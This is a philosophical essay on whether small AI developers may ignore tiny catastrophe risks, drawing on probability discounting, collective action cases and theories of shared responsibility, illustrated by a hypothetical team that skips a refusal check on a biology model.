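
We all ignore some risks of killing people. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook who is missing an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops. The cook thinks about the time, the effort and whether the shops are open, but not about the chance of a fatal accident on the way. Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow this. It multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so even the least likely outcome counts and may determine the choice.

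Smith gives two cases in which this seems to lead to the wrong decision. Suppose you think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as the death of an innocent person. If every headache is equally bad, the standard theory can represent your view only by making the death infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any positive chance is still infinity, so you could never drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, because you might run over and kill somebody.

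In the second case, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. You don't believe the threat but can't rule it out. If you give it a one-in-a-billion chance, and the resulting war would kill several billion people, then refusing leads to several expected deaths, and you ought to hand over the wallet. Choosing a lower probability hardly helps, because the stranger can always threaten something worse. Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging.

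Probability discounting avoids both results by treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. In Smith's formal version, a person removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then calculates expected utility as usual. Regulators similarly disregard risks they consider too small to deserve attention. They call these risks *de minimis*, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Avram Hiller points out in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* that potentially every food raises the risk of cancer by a minute amount, so a law against all carcinogens in food would ban almost all food.

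Nobody has found a principled place to put the threshold below which a risk can be ignored. Some risk managers propose a single figure for every purpose, which seems arbitrary. Others compare a new risk with similar risks that people already run in daily life, but those vary between times and places, and people don't always ignore them. Smith answers that a theory of rational choice need not set the threshold and can let each decision-maker choose it. That is reasonable for a theory, but it is little help in judging developers, since a developer free to choose any threshold can set it just above its own estimate of the danger.

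Hiller gives a more modest reason for ignoring some risks, which needs no such threshold. People have limited time and evidence, so they reasonably rely on simplified pictures of their options. Someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy compares a rough idea of each life. If the lawyer's salary turns out to be slightly higher than expected, the rough idea stays the same and the choice is no easier. Hiller proposes that if you are reasonably disregarding one consideration, you may usually disregard others of equal or lesser weight. He calls this the Principle of Comparable Disregard, and says it is a rule of thumb that fails when people apply it too many times in a row.

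Hiller tests the principle on driving. Drivers normally ignore the risk of killing someone in a crash, so under the principle they could also ignore the harm their exhaust does to the climate if that harm were clearly smaller. American traffic causes about 1.11 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. On the estimates Hiller uses, the carbon dioxide from driving the same distance takes away between about 17 and 220 years of human life. The climate harm is therefore not clearly smaller, and the principle does not justify ignoring it. Under the principle, people may still boil water for tea without thinking about the climate, since they already ignore the greater danger of scalding themselves.

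How much a risk matters here depends on both its probability and its harm. The three colleagues surely ignore the chance that a student will fall off a chair while reading one of their protocols, but they cannot infer from this that they may ignore an equally small chance of an epidemic. To justify ignoring that chance, they would have to find another risk, with about the same expected number of deaths, that they already rightly ignore.

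In Hiller's view, a harm is still a harm when people disregard it. They are excused only because working it out each time would take more effort than it is worth. He therefore recommends that people consider their emissions when they make larger plans, such as where to live and whether to own a car, rather than every time they drive. A developer could likewise decide once which checks all its models should get. But the excuse is weaker for a team if a member has already raised the question and proposed a test.

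### Slicing a risk until it disappears

The best-known objection to ignoring chances below a threshold is that whether a chance falls below it depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Smith imagines someone who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000. The chance of releasing asbestos dust is above it, so the risk counts. But the chances of releasing blue dust and brown dust are each 1 in 20,000, so anyone who lists them separately may ignore both and drill.

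Using the most detailed description of the outcomes does not help. If we distinguish every possible amount and mixture of plaster, wood and concrete dust, then every outcome of drilling, including the harmless ones, has a probability below the threshold, and no outcomes are left from which to calculate an expected utility.

Acts can be divided into small parts as easily as outcomes can. Hiller describes a driver who thinks that the emissions from a trip across the United States are too large to ignore, but that those from a short drive are not. The driver crosses the country by going from one town to the next, ignoring the emissions from each leg. A developer could ignore a model's risks in the same way by considering each version separately, or each pathogen that someone might ask it about. Expected value avoids this problem because the parts add up to the same total however the act is divided.

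Kosonen considers a version of discounting that ignores small chances of making a difference, which is close to what the small-chance argument requires. It can lead to preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe is 5%, and a donor called Shivani ignores any change in it of less than two percentage points. She has three options:

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Other lives saved |
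|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Pure AI safety | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed programme | 4% | 1 |

If Shivani compares the options two at a time, she prefers pure AI safety to the malaria charity, because a two-point change is large enough to count. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed programme, because she ignores the one-point change and two lives are better than one. But she prefers the mixed programme to pure AI safety, because she ignores the one-point change and one life is better than none. So whichever option she chooses, she prefers one of the others.

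Discounting a tiny risk to zero also leaves no reason to take a precaution against it, even one with no drawbacks. Hiller endorses an argument by Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson that it is wrong to impose even a tiny risk on people if doing so brings no benefit. Someone who treats the risk as zero cannot explain why this is wrong. This suggests that we ignore small risks partly because avoiding them would be a nuisance, in which case the size of the nuisance should matter as well as the size of the chance.

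In another of Smith's cases, somebody puts a bullet into one of a huge number of revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers, the chance of death is smaller than on a drive to the pharmacy. A threshold of probability cannot explain why most people would make the drive but refuse to take part in the revolver lottery, however many revolvers there were.

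Smith's solution uses a second kind of risk, normic risk, which depends on how much explanation an event would need if it happened. A death on the way to the pharmacy would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes. The gun firing would not, because the bullet was as likely to be in that chamber as in any other. Smith proposes that people may ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, and should weigh the rest by their probabilities as usual. The proposal also works for the lottery and the asbestos. If asbestos dust of some kind would not be abnormal, then blue dust and brown dust cannot both be abnormal.

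But as Smith acknowledges, normic risk fails in a case much like the problem of many developers. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and if any one gives way, the roof will fall. Builders have tested each support carefully, so its failure would be both improbable and abnormal. The chance that at least one fails may still be high. But a collapse would be just as abnormal as the failure of a single support, however many supports there are, so on Smith's proposal someone thinking of moving in might be allowed to ignore it. He leaves the problem open. Ordinary discounting does no better, because one can divide the collapse into 20 separate failures, each below the threshold.

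### Kosonen's asteroid

Kosonen's asteroid case shows what happens when everyone applies a threshold at once. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many agents each run a separate defence system that has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough of them try, one will very probably succeed. Trying requires a small sacrifice from each agent.

Some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. Let there be 100,000 defence systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and let every agent ignore chances below 1 in 1,000. If all of them launch, they will save the Earth with a probability of more than 99.99%. Each agent faces three possibilities:

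| | The asteroid hits whatever this agent does | This agent's launch would decide it | The asteroid misses whatever this agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Collision, and the cost of launching | No collision, but the cost of launching | No collision, but the cost of launching |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

Launching helps only in the middle column. The probability of that case is at most 1 in 10,000, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it. In the other two columns, launching changes nothing except that the agent pays for it, so the agent doesn't launch. All the others reason the same way, so nobody launches and the asteroid hits.

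These unselfish agents all want to save the Earth, agree about the facts, and follow the same theory correctly. Parfit called this sort of situation an Each-We Dilemma, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but the group does worse.

In a footnote, Kosonen describes a variant that fits small developers better. Many asteroids are heading towards the Earth. Each is very unlikely to hit it, but at least one probably will. Each defence system can target only one asteroid, and an agent who ignores tiny chances will not stop an asteroid that would almost certainly miss. Similarly, each developer can make only its own model safer, and that model would almost certainly do no great harm anyway.

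Kosonen says that to escape the dilemma, people who discount small probabilities have to accept what she calls Collective Difference-Making. They should consider whether everyone in the same position together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could do this by lowering the threshold below which they ignore a chance until such dilemmas no longer arise. Or they could evaluate all the agents' choices as if one person faced them in sequence, and ignore none of the chances if the total is above the threshold.

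Several moral theories could support launching. Groups, like individuals, may have reasons to act, and their members may have reasons to do their part. Rule consequentialists, who follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, would presumably accept a rule in favour of launching. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would be most glad to learn one had chosen, could also support it. If the agents think alike, one agent's decision to launch is evidence that the others will launch too. This reasoning has some force for developers, because a team that uses the small-chance argument to justify skipping a test has some evidence that similar teams are doing the same.

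Counting the group's chance also raises problems. We would have to decide who belongs to the group, and whether their choices must resemble ours or need only involve similarly small chances. It seems odd that what I should do about my own asteroid could depend on whether distant aliens face asteroids too. But if I leave the aliens out, they and we may all ignore our small chances and lose every planet. We may also not know how many others face such choices. Developers know more about this, since they can look up how many public models are on Hugging Face, though not how many are dangerous.

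A more basic objection is that nobody controls the group. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, sets out the underlying principle that whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, with everyone else's acts held fixed. The principle is attractive because it holds people responsible only for what they can control. If I know that nobody else will launch, I am choosing between one launch and none, so it is irrelevant that 100,000 launches would succeed. Spiekermann eventually gives up the principle and tentatively suggests that an act can also be wrong because of the harm it could cause together with other people's possible acts.

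But one can keep the principle without accepting that agents may ignore small chances. Suppose the asteroid would kill eight billion people. If nobody else launches, one launch saves 800,000 lives on average. If all the others launch, one more saves about 36, because there is a very small chance that the others all miss. An agent who compares only its own two options, and multiplies lives by probability as Parfit did, will launch in either case unless the cost of launching is worse than 36 deaths. The disaster comes from treating 1 in 10,000 as zero, and an agent who never does so need not consider the group's combined chance.

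Kosonen draws a similar conclusion about donations. By her figures, a gift of $10,000 to AI safety might lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, which looks small enough to ignore, but a billion dollars might lower it by at least 1 in 100,000. If we ought to count what all donors can do together, the chance is not negligible, and if we ought not to, discounting is implausible because it leads to disasters like the one in the asteroid case. This is a good argument against any general permission to ignore small chances. However, someone could still accept an occasional collective disaster in order to avoid ever giving in to Pascal's mugger, since every theory here has some unwelcome result.

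### Wanting to make the difference oneself

People can also neglect small chances without using a threshold, because they dislike the thought of their efforts achieving nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine this attitude, which they call difference-making risk aversion, in *On the desire to make a difference*. Someone who has it would rather do a modest amount of good for certain than take a gamble that would do slightly more on average but might do none.

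Two people, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two lives for certain but also does some harm, say a tenth as bad as a death. The risky option saves either four lives or none, with equal chances. The two risky options are linked so that if one fails, the other succeeds.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Both choose the safe option | 4 lives saved, with harm equal to 0.2 of a death |
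| Both choose the risky option | 4 lives saved for certain, with no harm |

If Rio and Renzo dislike risk enough, both choose the safe option, because neither wants to be the one who saves nobody. The result is certain to be worse than if both had taken the risk. Neither is mistaken about the facts or about what the other would do. They would have chosen better if they had worried about the total number of lives saved instead of the number each saved.

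People who dislike unknown probabilities can also do less good as a group. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn, and someone draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba saves ten lives if her urn yields a black ball, and Rochana saves ten if hers yields a red one. A win on the unknown urn does slightly more good. If both bet on that urn, exactly one of them will win, so the extra good is guaranteed. But if each dislikes not knowing her own odds, they will both choose the familiar urn and do less good. Nobody has measured the chance that a small developer's model will cause a catastrophe, so the same dislike could lead developers to choose work with more predictable benefits over safety work.

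The three colleagues could spend the two weeks adding protocols, which would certainly help some students, or checking the model's refusals, which would almost certainly not prevent an epidemic. Adding protocols is more satisfying, and a team that wants to be sure of doing some good will choose it. If thousands of teams make the same choice, students get many more protocols, but the combined risk of an epidemic stays the same.

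Greaves and colleagues claim that such preferences do not express pure benevolence, which is concern for how the world goes rather than for one's own part in it. They do not say that the preferences are always wrong. People may also want their lives to be meaningful. Rio and Renzo could avoid the bad result by caring about the risk in what they achieve together, but then it is hard to say why the group should include only two people. Greaves and colleagues add that ignoring tiny probabilities causes much the same problem. A donor who takes the danger of human extinction seriously may still ignore the chance that her own gift will prevent it, much as a small developer may take AI catastrophe seriously but ignore the chance that its own model will cause one.

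### Whether some act must trigger the harm

In the cases so far, each agent has had its own small chance of causing or preventing the disaster. In other cases, the harm depends on how many people act. Kagan (2011) argued that one more act might matter in these cases even when it seems to make no difference. If many people together cause a harm, there must be some number of acts at which it happens or gets worse, and anyone's act might be the one that reaches that number.

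His example is buying a chicken. A shop does not order one more bird every time it sells one. Suppose that it orders another T chickens after every T sales. A customer who has no idea how many have been sold has a 1 in T chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of one purchase is

(1 / T) × T = 1 chicken

The customer doesn't need to know T, because it cancels out. Most purchases make no difference, but a few make a large one, so the average effect is the same as if every purchase had made a small difference.

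Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this calculation because people often know more about their situation than Kagan assumes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. His neighbour buys the rest and burns them in a stove. Richard would print more next month only if he sold over 18,000. Buying one T-shirt would therefore make a difference only if this month's sales came to exactly 18,001. There is virtually no chance of that, so the expected effect of the purchase is practically zero. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain similar buffers.

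Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them. A purchase is then less likely to make a difference, but any difference it makes is likely to be larger. Richard's customers can ignore the threshold because the example specifies his sales figures and plans. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the world's chicken trade, particularly of how lower profits now will affect farmers' investments years later. Hedden accepts, however, that reasoning alone cannot settle the matter, because expected effects depend on a person's evidence.

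This is probably the most that a small developer can get from philosophy. The developer may use evidence that its chance of causing a catastrophe is far smaller than average, but may not ignore the chance just because it is small. A team that has compared its model with existing ones and found that it gives no extra help with anything dangerous is in the position of Richard's customers, while a team that merely assumes this is in the position of someone buying a chicken.

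Julia Nefsky criticised Kagan on a different point in 2011, denying that every case must have a threshold. In Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, a thousand people each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but after a thousand presses all are in agony. Kagan says that one of the presses must have made things worse. Nefsky objects that this merely dismisses an ancient puzzle, the sorites, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. Spiekermann defends the possibility of such cases by comparing pain with colour. We may be unable to distinguish any two neighbouring shades in a series, although the first and last are plainly different.

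Hedden answers that two pains can differ even when the victim cannot tell them apart. If every pain in the series were exactly as bad as the one before it, the last would be as bad as the first, which is false. So at least one press makes the pain worse, even if the victim cannot tell which. Chappell adds that the average press must give each of a thousand victims a thousandth of the full torture, which is as much pain as fully torturing one person.

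The dispute about pain hardly affects catastrophes, because nobody doubts that an epidemic makes things worse. Nefsky set aside cases in which each person has a small chance of triggering a result regardless of what the others do. Small developers whose dangers are independent of one another are in that position, so the reason for each to take care does not depend on Kagan's claim about thresholds.

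### When the small-chance argument survives

Parfit's calculation shows that the fourth premise of the small-chance argument is wrong as it stands, because the premise mentions only the probability. Suppose the two-week check would lower the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by one in a million. It would then save one life on average, and few people would think two weeks too much work for that. If it would lower the chance by only one in a billion, a person would have to work on such checks for about 38 years to save one life on average, and might reasonably decide that the time was better spent on something else. The team may skip the check in the second case, but only because it has compared the expected benefit with the work required, which anyone who accepts expected value can agree with.

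To defend the premise when expected harms are larger, a developer needs a threshold for ignoring risks that is higher than its own chance of causing a catastrophe. It also needs a reason to divide the possibilities by whether its own model is the dangerous one, and a reason not to count the other developers. The asbestos case makes the division look arbitrary, and the asteroid case shows what can follow from leaving out the other developers. A developer can consistently accept those results, but it has to admit that if its threshold is above one in a million, its rule would let a nuclear engineer ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Hiller's argument needs no threshold, but it covers only risks that matter as little as others we rightly ignore and that would take too much effort to work out.

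A sceptic may still feel that worrying about AI catastrophe is like paying Pascal's mugger. Whether the comparison is fair depends on why the chance is small. Kosonen notes that even if an enormous number of people paid the same mugger, the chance that any of them would benefit would remain tiny, because he either has magical powers or does not. The asteroid defences are different because each may succeed where the others fail, so their chances add up.

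A developer's chance of causing a catastrophe could be small for either of two reasons. If some models of this kind are dangerous and the developer's own is probably not among them, the chances add up across developers, and ignoring them leads to the same result as in the asteroid case. If it is extremely unlikely that any such model could contribute to a catastrophe, 10,000 developers together face hardly more risk than one. Someone who discounts small probabilities can then consistently ignore that risk, but it no longer matters that thousands of other teams publish similar models. The argument depends entirely on what the models can do, and the three colleagues would learn more about that by running the check.

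## Who is responsible when many people contribute to a harm

Suppose the three colleagues skip the two-week check and publish their Korean protocol assistant on Friday. A year later, a biology student asks it how to grow a sample. The base model would have warned that the work needs a secure laboratory, but the company's extra training has made such warnings rare. The student sees no warning, works at an ordinary bench and starts an outbreak that kills 2,000 people. At least five parties contributed, and each can blame the others: the person who collected the protocols, the large company that made the base model, the three colleagues, the website that hosts the download, and the student.

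In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever was in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and how knowingly and freely they had acted.

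### When a contributor deserves blame

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the usual conditions for moral responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was one of its causes, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In the outbreak, every contributor has an excuse under each condition.

| Contributor | "My part made no difference" | "I couldn't have known" | "I had no choice" |
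|---|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Other collections held the same protocols. | I gathered them for a search engine, before anyone trained models on such data. | My funder required me to publish them. |
| Base-model developer | The company could have used a rival's model. | We had never heard of this company. | We couldn't recall the weights after release. |
| Three colleagues | Other teams were about to publish similar assistants. | The base model's card said that it gave safety warnings. | We couldn't afford outside testers. |
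| Host | Another site had the same file. | Nobody reported the file to us. | We can't test every upload. |
| Student | Someone else in the laboratory was about to run the same experiment. | The assistant gave no warning. | My supervisor set the task and the deadline. |

The claim to have made no difference relies on a simple test of causation, under which something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest a better test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Say the student could have downloaded the file from either of two sites and used the first. That site, the file and the experiment were together enough to start the outbreak, but the file and the experiment would not have been enough without the site. So the first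 site was a cause, even though the student would otherwise have used the second.

This test counts all five contributors as causes, but it also counts the company that supplied the laboratory's electricity. Thompson points out that being one cause among many does not make anyone responsible for the whole outcome. To single people out, we also have to ask who failed to do what we could expect of them. An executive may have contributed less to an oil spill than the workers on the rig, but we may still cite the executive's neglect of duty as one of its most important causes.

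Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. People can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The three colleagues therefore can't use ignorance as an excuse, because one of them had said before the release that the extra training might have weakened the model's refusals. The data collector has a much better case for being excused.

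People who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson cites Aristotle's sea captain, who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship in a storm. The captain still chose to lose the cargo, even though the storm was outside his control. The three colleagues could not afford outside testers, but they could have waited two weeks.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. None of the five is responsible for 2,000 deaths in the way a murderer would be. But three identifiable people published a biology model without checking its refusals, and the base-model developer may have failed to mention that further training can remove them. Responsibility for these failures is much easier to assign than responsibility for the outbreak as a whole. If the student had wanted to start an epidemic, most of the blame would be the student's, but the other failures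 would be the same.

The base-model developer's failure does not reduce the company's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that contributors divide among themselves. The company can therefore justify leaving safety to another party only if that party has a duty to do the check and the company has good reason to believe that it will. Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which according to Porter and colleagues can mean causing something, having a duty that comes with one's role, being liable in law, or deserving moral blame. A developer who says that safety is not its responsibility is usually denying a duty. Even if it is right, it may still be a cause of the harm, and a court may still make it pay.

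If we apply these conditions carefully, we can blame more people than the table suggests, but the problem remains. In this case, a few people were somewhat careless and 2,000 died. Thompson concedes that after a large disaster, the harm may exceed the total blame we can fairly assign to individuals.

### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She thought that people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for, and she feared that nobody would do so in a computerised society. Many hands was one of four barriers to accountability she described. The second was the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which made programmers' mistakes look like natural hazards. The third was blaming the computer, although a computer, like a bullet, cannot intend harm. The fourth was that software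 companies claimed strong ownership of their products while denying liability for what the products did.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the four barriers and found that machine learning had made them harder to overcome. Different people may define a model's task, choose its data, train it, pick the best version and monitor it after release. A bias can enter with the data and grow when someone selects the final version. Many people also build the base model, and they cannot foresee every way others will use it. If nobody has said which uses are suitable, it is hard to decide who should have prevented an unsuitable one. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

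Developers can blame bugs more easily than they could in 1996, because some error is normal in machine learning. If a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94% of the time, its makers can say that a missed tumour is one of the errors they expected. If it does worse than 94% in use, they can call the shortfall a bug. Cooper and colleagues note that when people reject one of these excuses, developers can switch to the other. The same could happen with safety tests. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, the 2% it answers can look like a fact about the model, even though somebody decided that 98% was good enough to release it.

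Blaming the computer has also become easier. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that training combines the judgements of the people who supplied a model's data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles, but that when the model fails, others overlook these people and say it has "gone rogue". Singhal criticises the leading laboratories' safety policies and the laws based on them, though these also place duties on developers. Tracing a failure back to everyone whose judgement went into a model could spread the blame over millions of people who merely wrote something online. Singhal avoids this by judging people's responsibility by their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene, which are close to the ordinary conditions for blame.

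Cooper and colleagues illustrate ownership without liability with companies that cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors, or blame users for accidents that a misleading design helped to cause. This fits small open-source developers less well. They also deny liability, but they give their models away and often publish the details. Denying liability is fairer for someone who earns nothing from a model than for a company that sells one.

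People can also overcome the barriers. When researchers found that algorithms treated some groups unfairly, many of them traced the unfairness to unbalanced data and designed training methods to correct it, rather than dismissing it as a bug or an unavoidable property of statistics. Developers now face higher expectations.

Complexity can disperse responsibility by accident, but Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in 2023 that firms can also arrange their supply chains to disperse it. For example, a firm might keep control of a model while its contracts make each customer answer for the results. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, think instead that AI supply chains grew out of many separate transactions with little shared planning, which led participants to assume that they had minimal responsibility. But they agree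 that this benefits the powerful firms and leaves others with the risk.

A large company can release a base model on terms that leave safety to whoever adapts it, while keeping secret the training data that a three-person company would need to check the model properly. The large company is then treating safety as the small company's job, and it makes little practical difference to the small company whether anyone planned this. The finished assistant will go untested if each company expects the other to test it.

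### Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

The replaceability argument applies to future choices as well as past blame. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed it in a well-known 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because the project will go ahead anyway.

Glover distinguished the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that its difference is too small to matter. In his best-known case, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one person's bowl, each plainly harms that person. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry.

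Developers who call themselves replaceable often have only the weaker claim, that the difference is small. Another team might release a similar model a month later, or might probably release one but not certainly. Let H be the harm that a release would do if nobody else released the same thing, and r the chance that somebody else will. The expected harm that a team adds, ignoring any delay, is

(1 − r) × H

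If a model's release would cause 100 deaths and a team is 95% sure that someone else will release it anyway, the team's own release still adds five expected deaths. The team may also have a bad reason for being sure. If twenty teams each release the model because they expect the others to, they will all be right, even though perhaps none of them would have released it otherwise.

Now suppose that r really is 1, as in an example from Derek Parfit. X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. If X had not fired, the victim would still have died, and the same is true of Y. If we judge each shot only by its own effects, neither did any harm. Parfit called it the second mistake in moral mathematics to judge acts only in this way, because an act can be wrong when it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

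To decide which acts belong to the set, Chappell explains, Parfit counts the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Whether someone belongs to that group therefore depends on what they would have done if the others had held back. Suppose Sam is about to kill someone, and Jane can save another person's life only by killing Sam's victim first. If Jane acts only because the victim is about to die anyway, she is outside the group, since Sam alone could have prevented the death. If she would have killed the victim even if Sam had held back, she and Sam both act wrongly.

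Suppose twenty teams release the same dangerous model, and a single release is enough to do the harm. If each team would have released it whatever the others did, then only all twenty together could have prevented the harm, and they all acted wrongly. A twenty-first team that releases the model only because the others are doing so is outside the group. But each of the twenty might also claim to be releasing only because the others are. If each would have held back had it known that the rest would, then any nineteen of them could have prevented the harm, and Parfit's principle does not settle which nineteen are to blame. These teams need an agreement not to release the model. A team that has never tried to make one has given little evidence that its release depends on the others.

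The philosopher Frank Jackson defended judging each act by itself. His main argument, as reported in Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), is that consequentialists care about how the world goes, and whether X joins in affects only who does the killing. On this view, a consequentialist has no reason to tell X not to shoot. Jackson added that a real X could never be certain that Y's bullet would kill, so the risk of making a difference is enough to make X's act wrong. The formula above implies that most real releases of dangerous models are wrong for the same reason, without any appeal to sets of acts.

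Parfit himself sometimes treated replaceability as a good reason. In one of his examples, you can help three people rescue a hundred trapped miners, or save ten other people on your own. If you don't join the three, someone else will and the miners will still be saved, so you should save the ten. The replaceability argument is strongest in cases like this. It can justify releasing a well-tested model before someone else releases a carelessly developed one, but not the three colleagues' decision to skip their check.

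Ben Eggleston replied to Jackson that consequentialists can ignore who does the killing when they compare outcomes but consider it when they judge conduct. Petersson was not convinced. In one example they discuss, I can kill one of your parents or let you kill them both. A consequentialist would think better of me for killing one, but only because fewer people die, so the example does not show that it matters who does the killing.

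Petersson himself answers that each bullet was a sufficient cause of death. A shot can be wrong because it tends to cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. This is a fact about the shot, so X is not guilty merely by belonging to a group. He thinks the question matters in practice, because the crew of a single trawler may be right that the cod will disappear whether or not they fish.

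For AI, Petersson's answer has the advantage of not blaming most small developers. On this view, it is wrong to release a model that could give dangerous help by itself, even if nineteen others could give the same help, but releasing a harmless model does not become wrong because thousands of teams publish models. But the view seems to condemn too much. A new textbook could also be a sufficient cause of the misuse of its information, even if every good library already has that information. The natural reply is that textbooks together do far more good than harm. A developer could say the same of open-weight models, but would then have to defend all the releases together, and could no longer argue that its own release makes no difference.

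Thompson has a different objection to the replaceability argument, which excuses one person because others would have done the same thing. Each of those others could use the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible. This is a convincing reply to someone avoiding blame after a disaster. It is weaker against a team that is still deciding whether to go ahead, because the team may accept that it would share the blame but reasonably ask whether holding back would save anyone.

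### What a small developer might owe

One remedy is to blame the group. For Thompson, the attractions of holding an organisation responsible are that it avoids unfairly singling out individuals and that an organisation is better able to compensate victims and reform itself. That may suit a large laboratory, but the developers on Hugging Face have no common budget and nobody who can decide for them all. Blaming them as a group would make a hobbyist with a harmless model share the guilt for a stranger's outbreak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks how we can blame groups for what a few members did without treating the others unjustly. Thompson also worries that, in practice, no one is likely to do anything if everyone is responsible.

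Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms with many contributors, and would place it on whoever is best able to prevent them. Most small developers would not be liable under this rule. But in the outbreak, the three-person company was best able to prevent the harm, and it could not have paid damages for 2,000 deaths.

Another possibility is to assign duties before anything goes wrong, and Thompson calls his version of this prospective design responsibility. An organisation names particular people to look for faults in how it works. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, however many others contributed to the disaster. Past mistakes still matter. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and Thompson thinks this made its report a poorer guide for future decision makers.

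For the three colleagues, appointing an overseer would mean naming one of them to check each model, with the power to delay its release. This takes almost no time or money and would have settled their disagreement. But Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements conflict, since people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. In a company of three, the overseer is also a co-owner who wants to publish on Friday. Porter and colleagues say that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties, and the overseer's duty fails the last test. A loose online collective has a worse problem, because nobody has the authority to appoint an overseer.

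The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the social connection model of responsibility for injustices that arise when many people pursue their own goals within accepted rules, as in the sweatshop clothing trade. In her model, everyone who takes part in such a system shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

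*Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* (Robinson, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) applied the model to open-source tools for making deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered, for instance by replacing one person's face with another's. It cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes were pornography made without the subject's consent. Many novices joined these projects just to learn about AI, but the projects' habits helped abusers. Members called the people in the videos "faces" or "data", seldom discussed how the videos affected them, and valued pornographic examples as a way to learn techniques.

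Robinson and colleagues ask contributors to question such habits and to think about which projects deserve their work. They also stress the choice of licence. The General Public License lets anyone use, study, share and modify the software for any purpose, and a project with many contributors could hardly trace them all later to ask for a change of licence. Its founders therefore have the most influence before the first release, when they could choose something like the Hippocratic licence, which forbids uses that violate human rights law.

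It is realistic to ask this of a small developer, but someone who makes abusive videos is unlikely to obey a licence. Bans also have limits. When Reddit banned this pornography, much of the community moved to other sites. Acting together can achieve more. Over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some specialists refused to build a security feature it needed. Google did not renew the contract. But these people shared an employer that needed their skills, whereas no one depends on the average person who uploads a model.

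The main objection to Young's model is that it spreads responsibility so widely that it gives little guidance about who must do what. It even assigns responsibility to the victims, because they have the strongest interest in change. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that Young says little about how people should organise. The model also fits everyday harms better than rare catastrophes. Deepfake abuse happens constantly, so contributors can see what their project's habits lead to. People who fine-tune biology models may never see an outbreak, and they have no victims to listen to until it is too late to prevent one.

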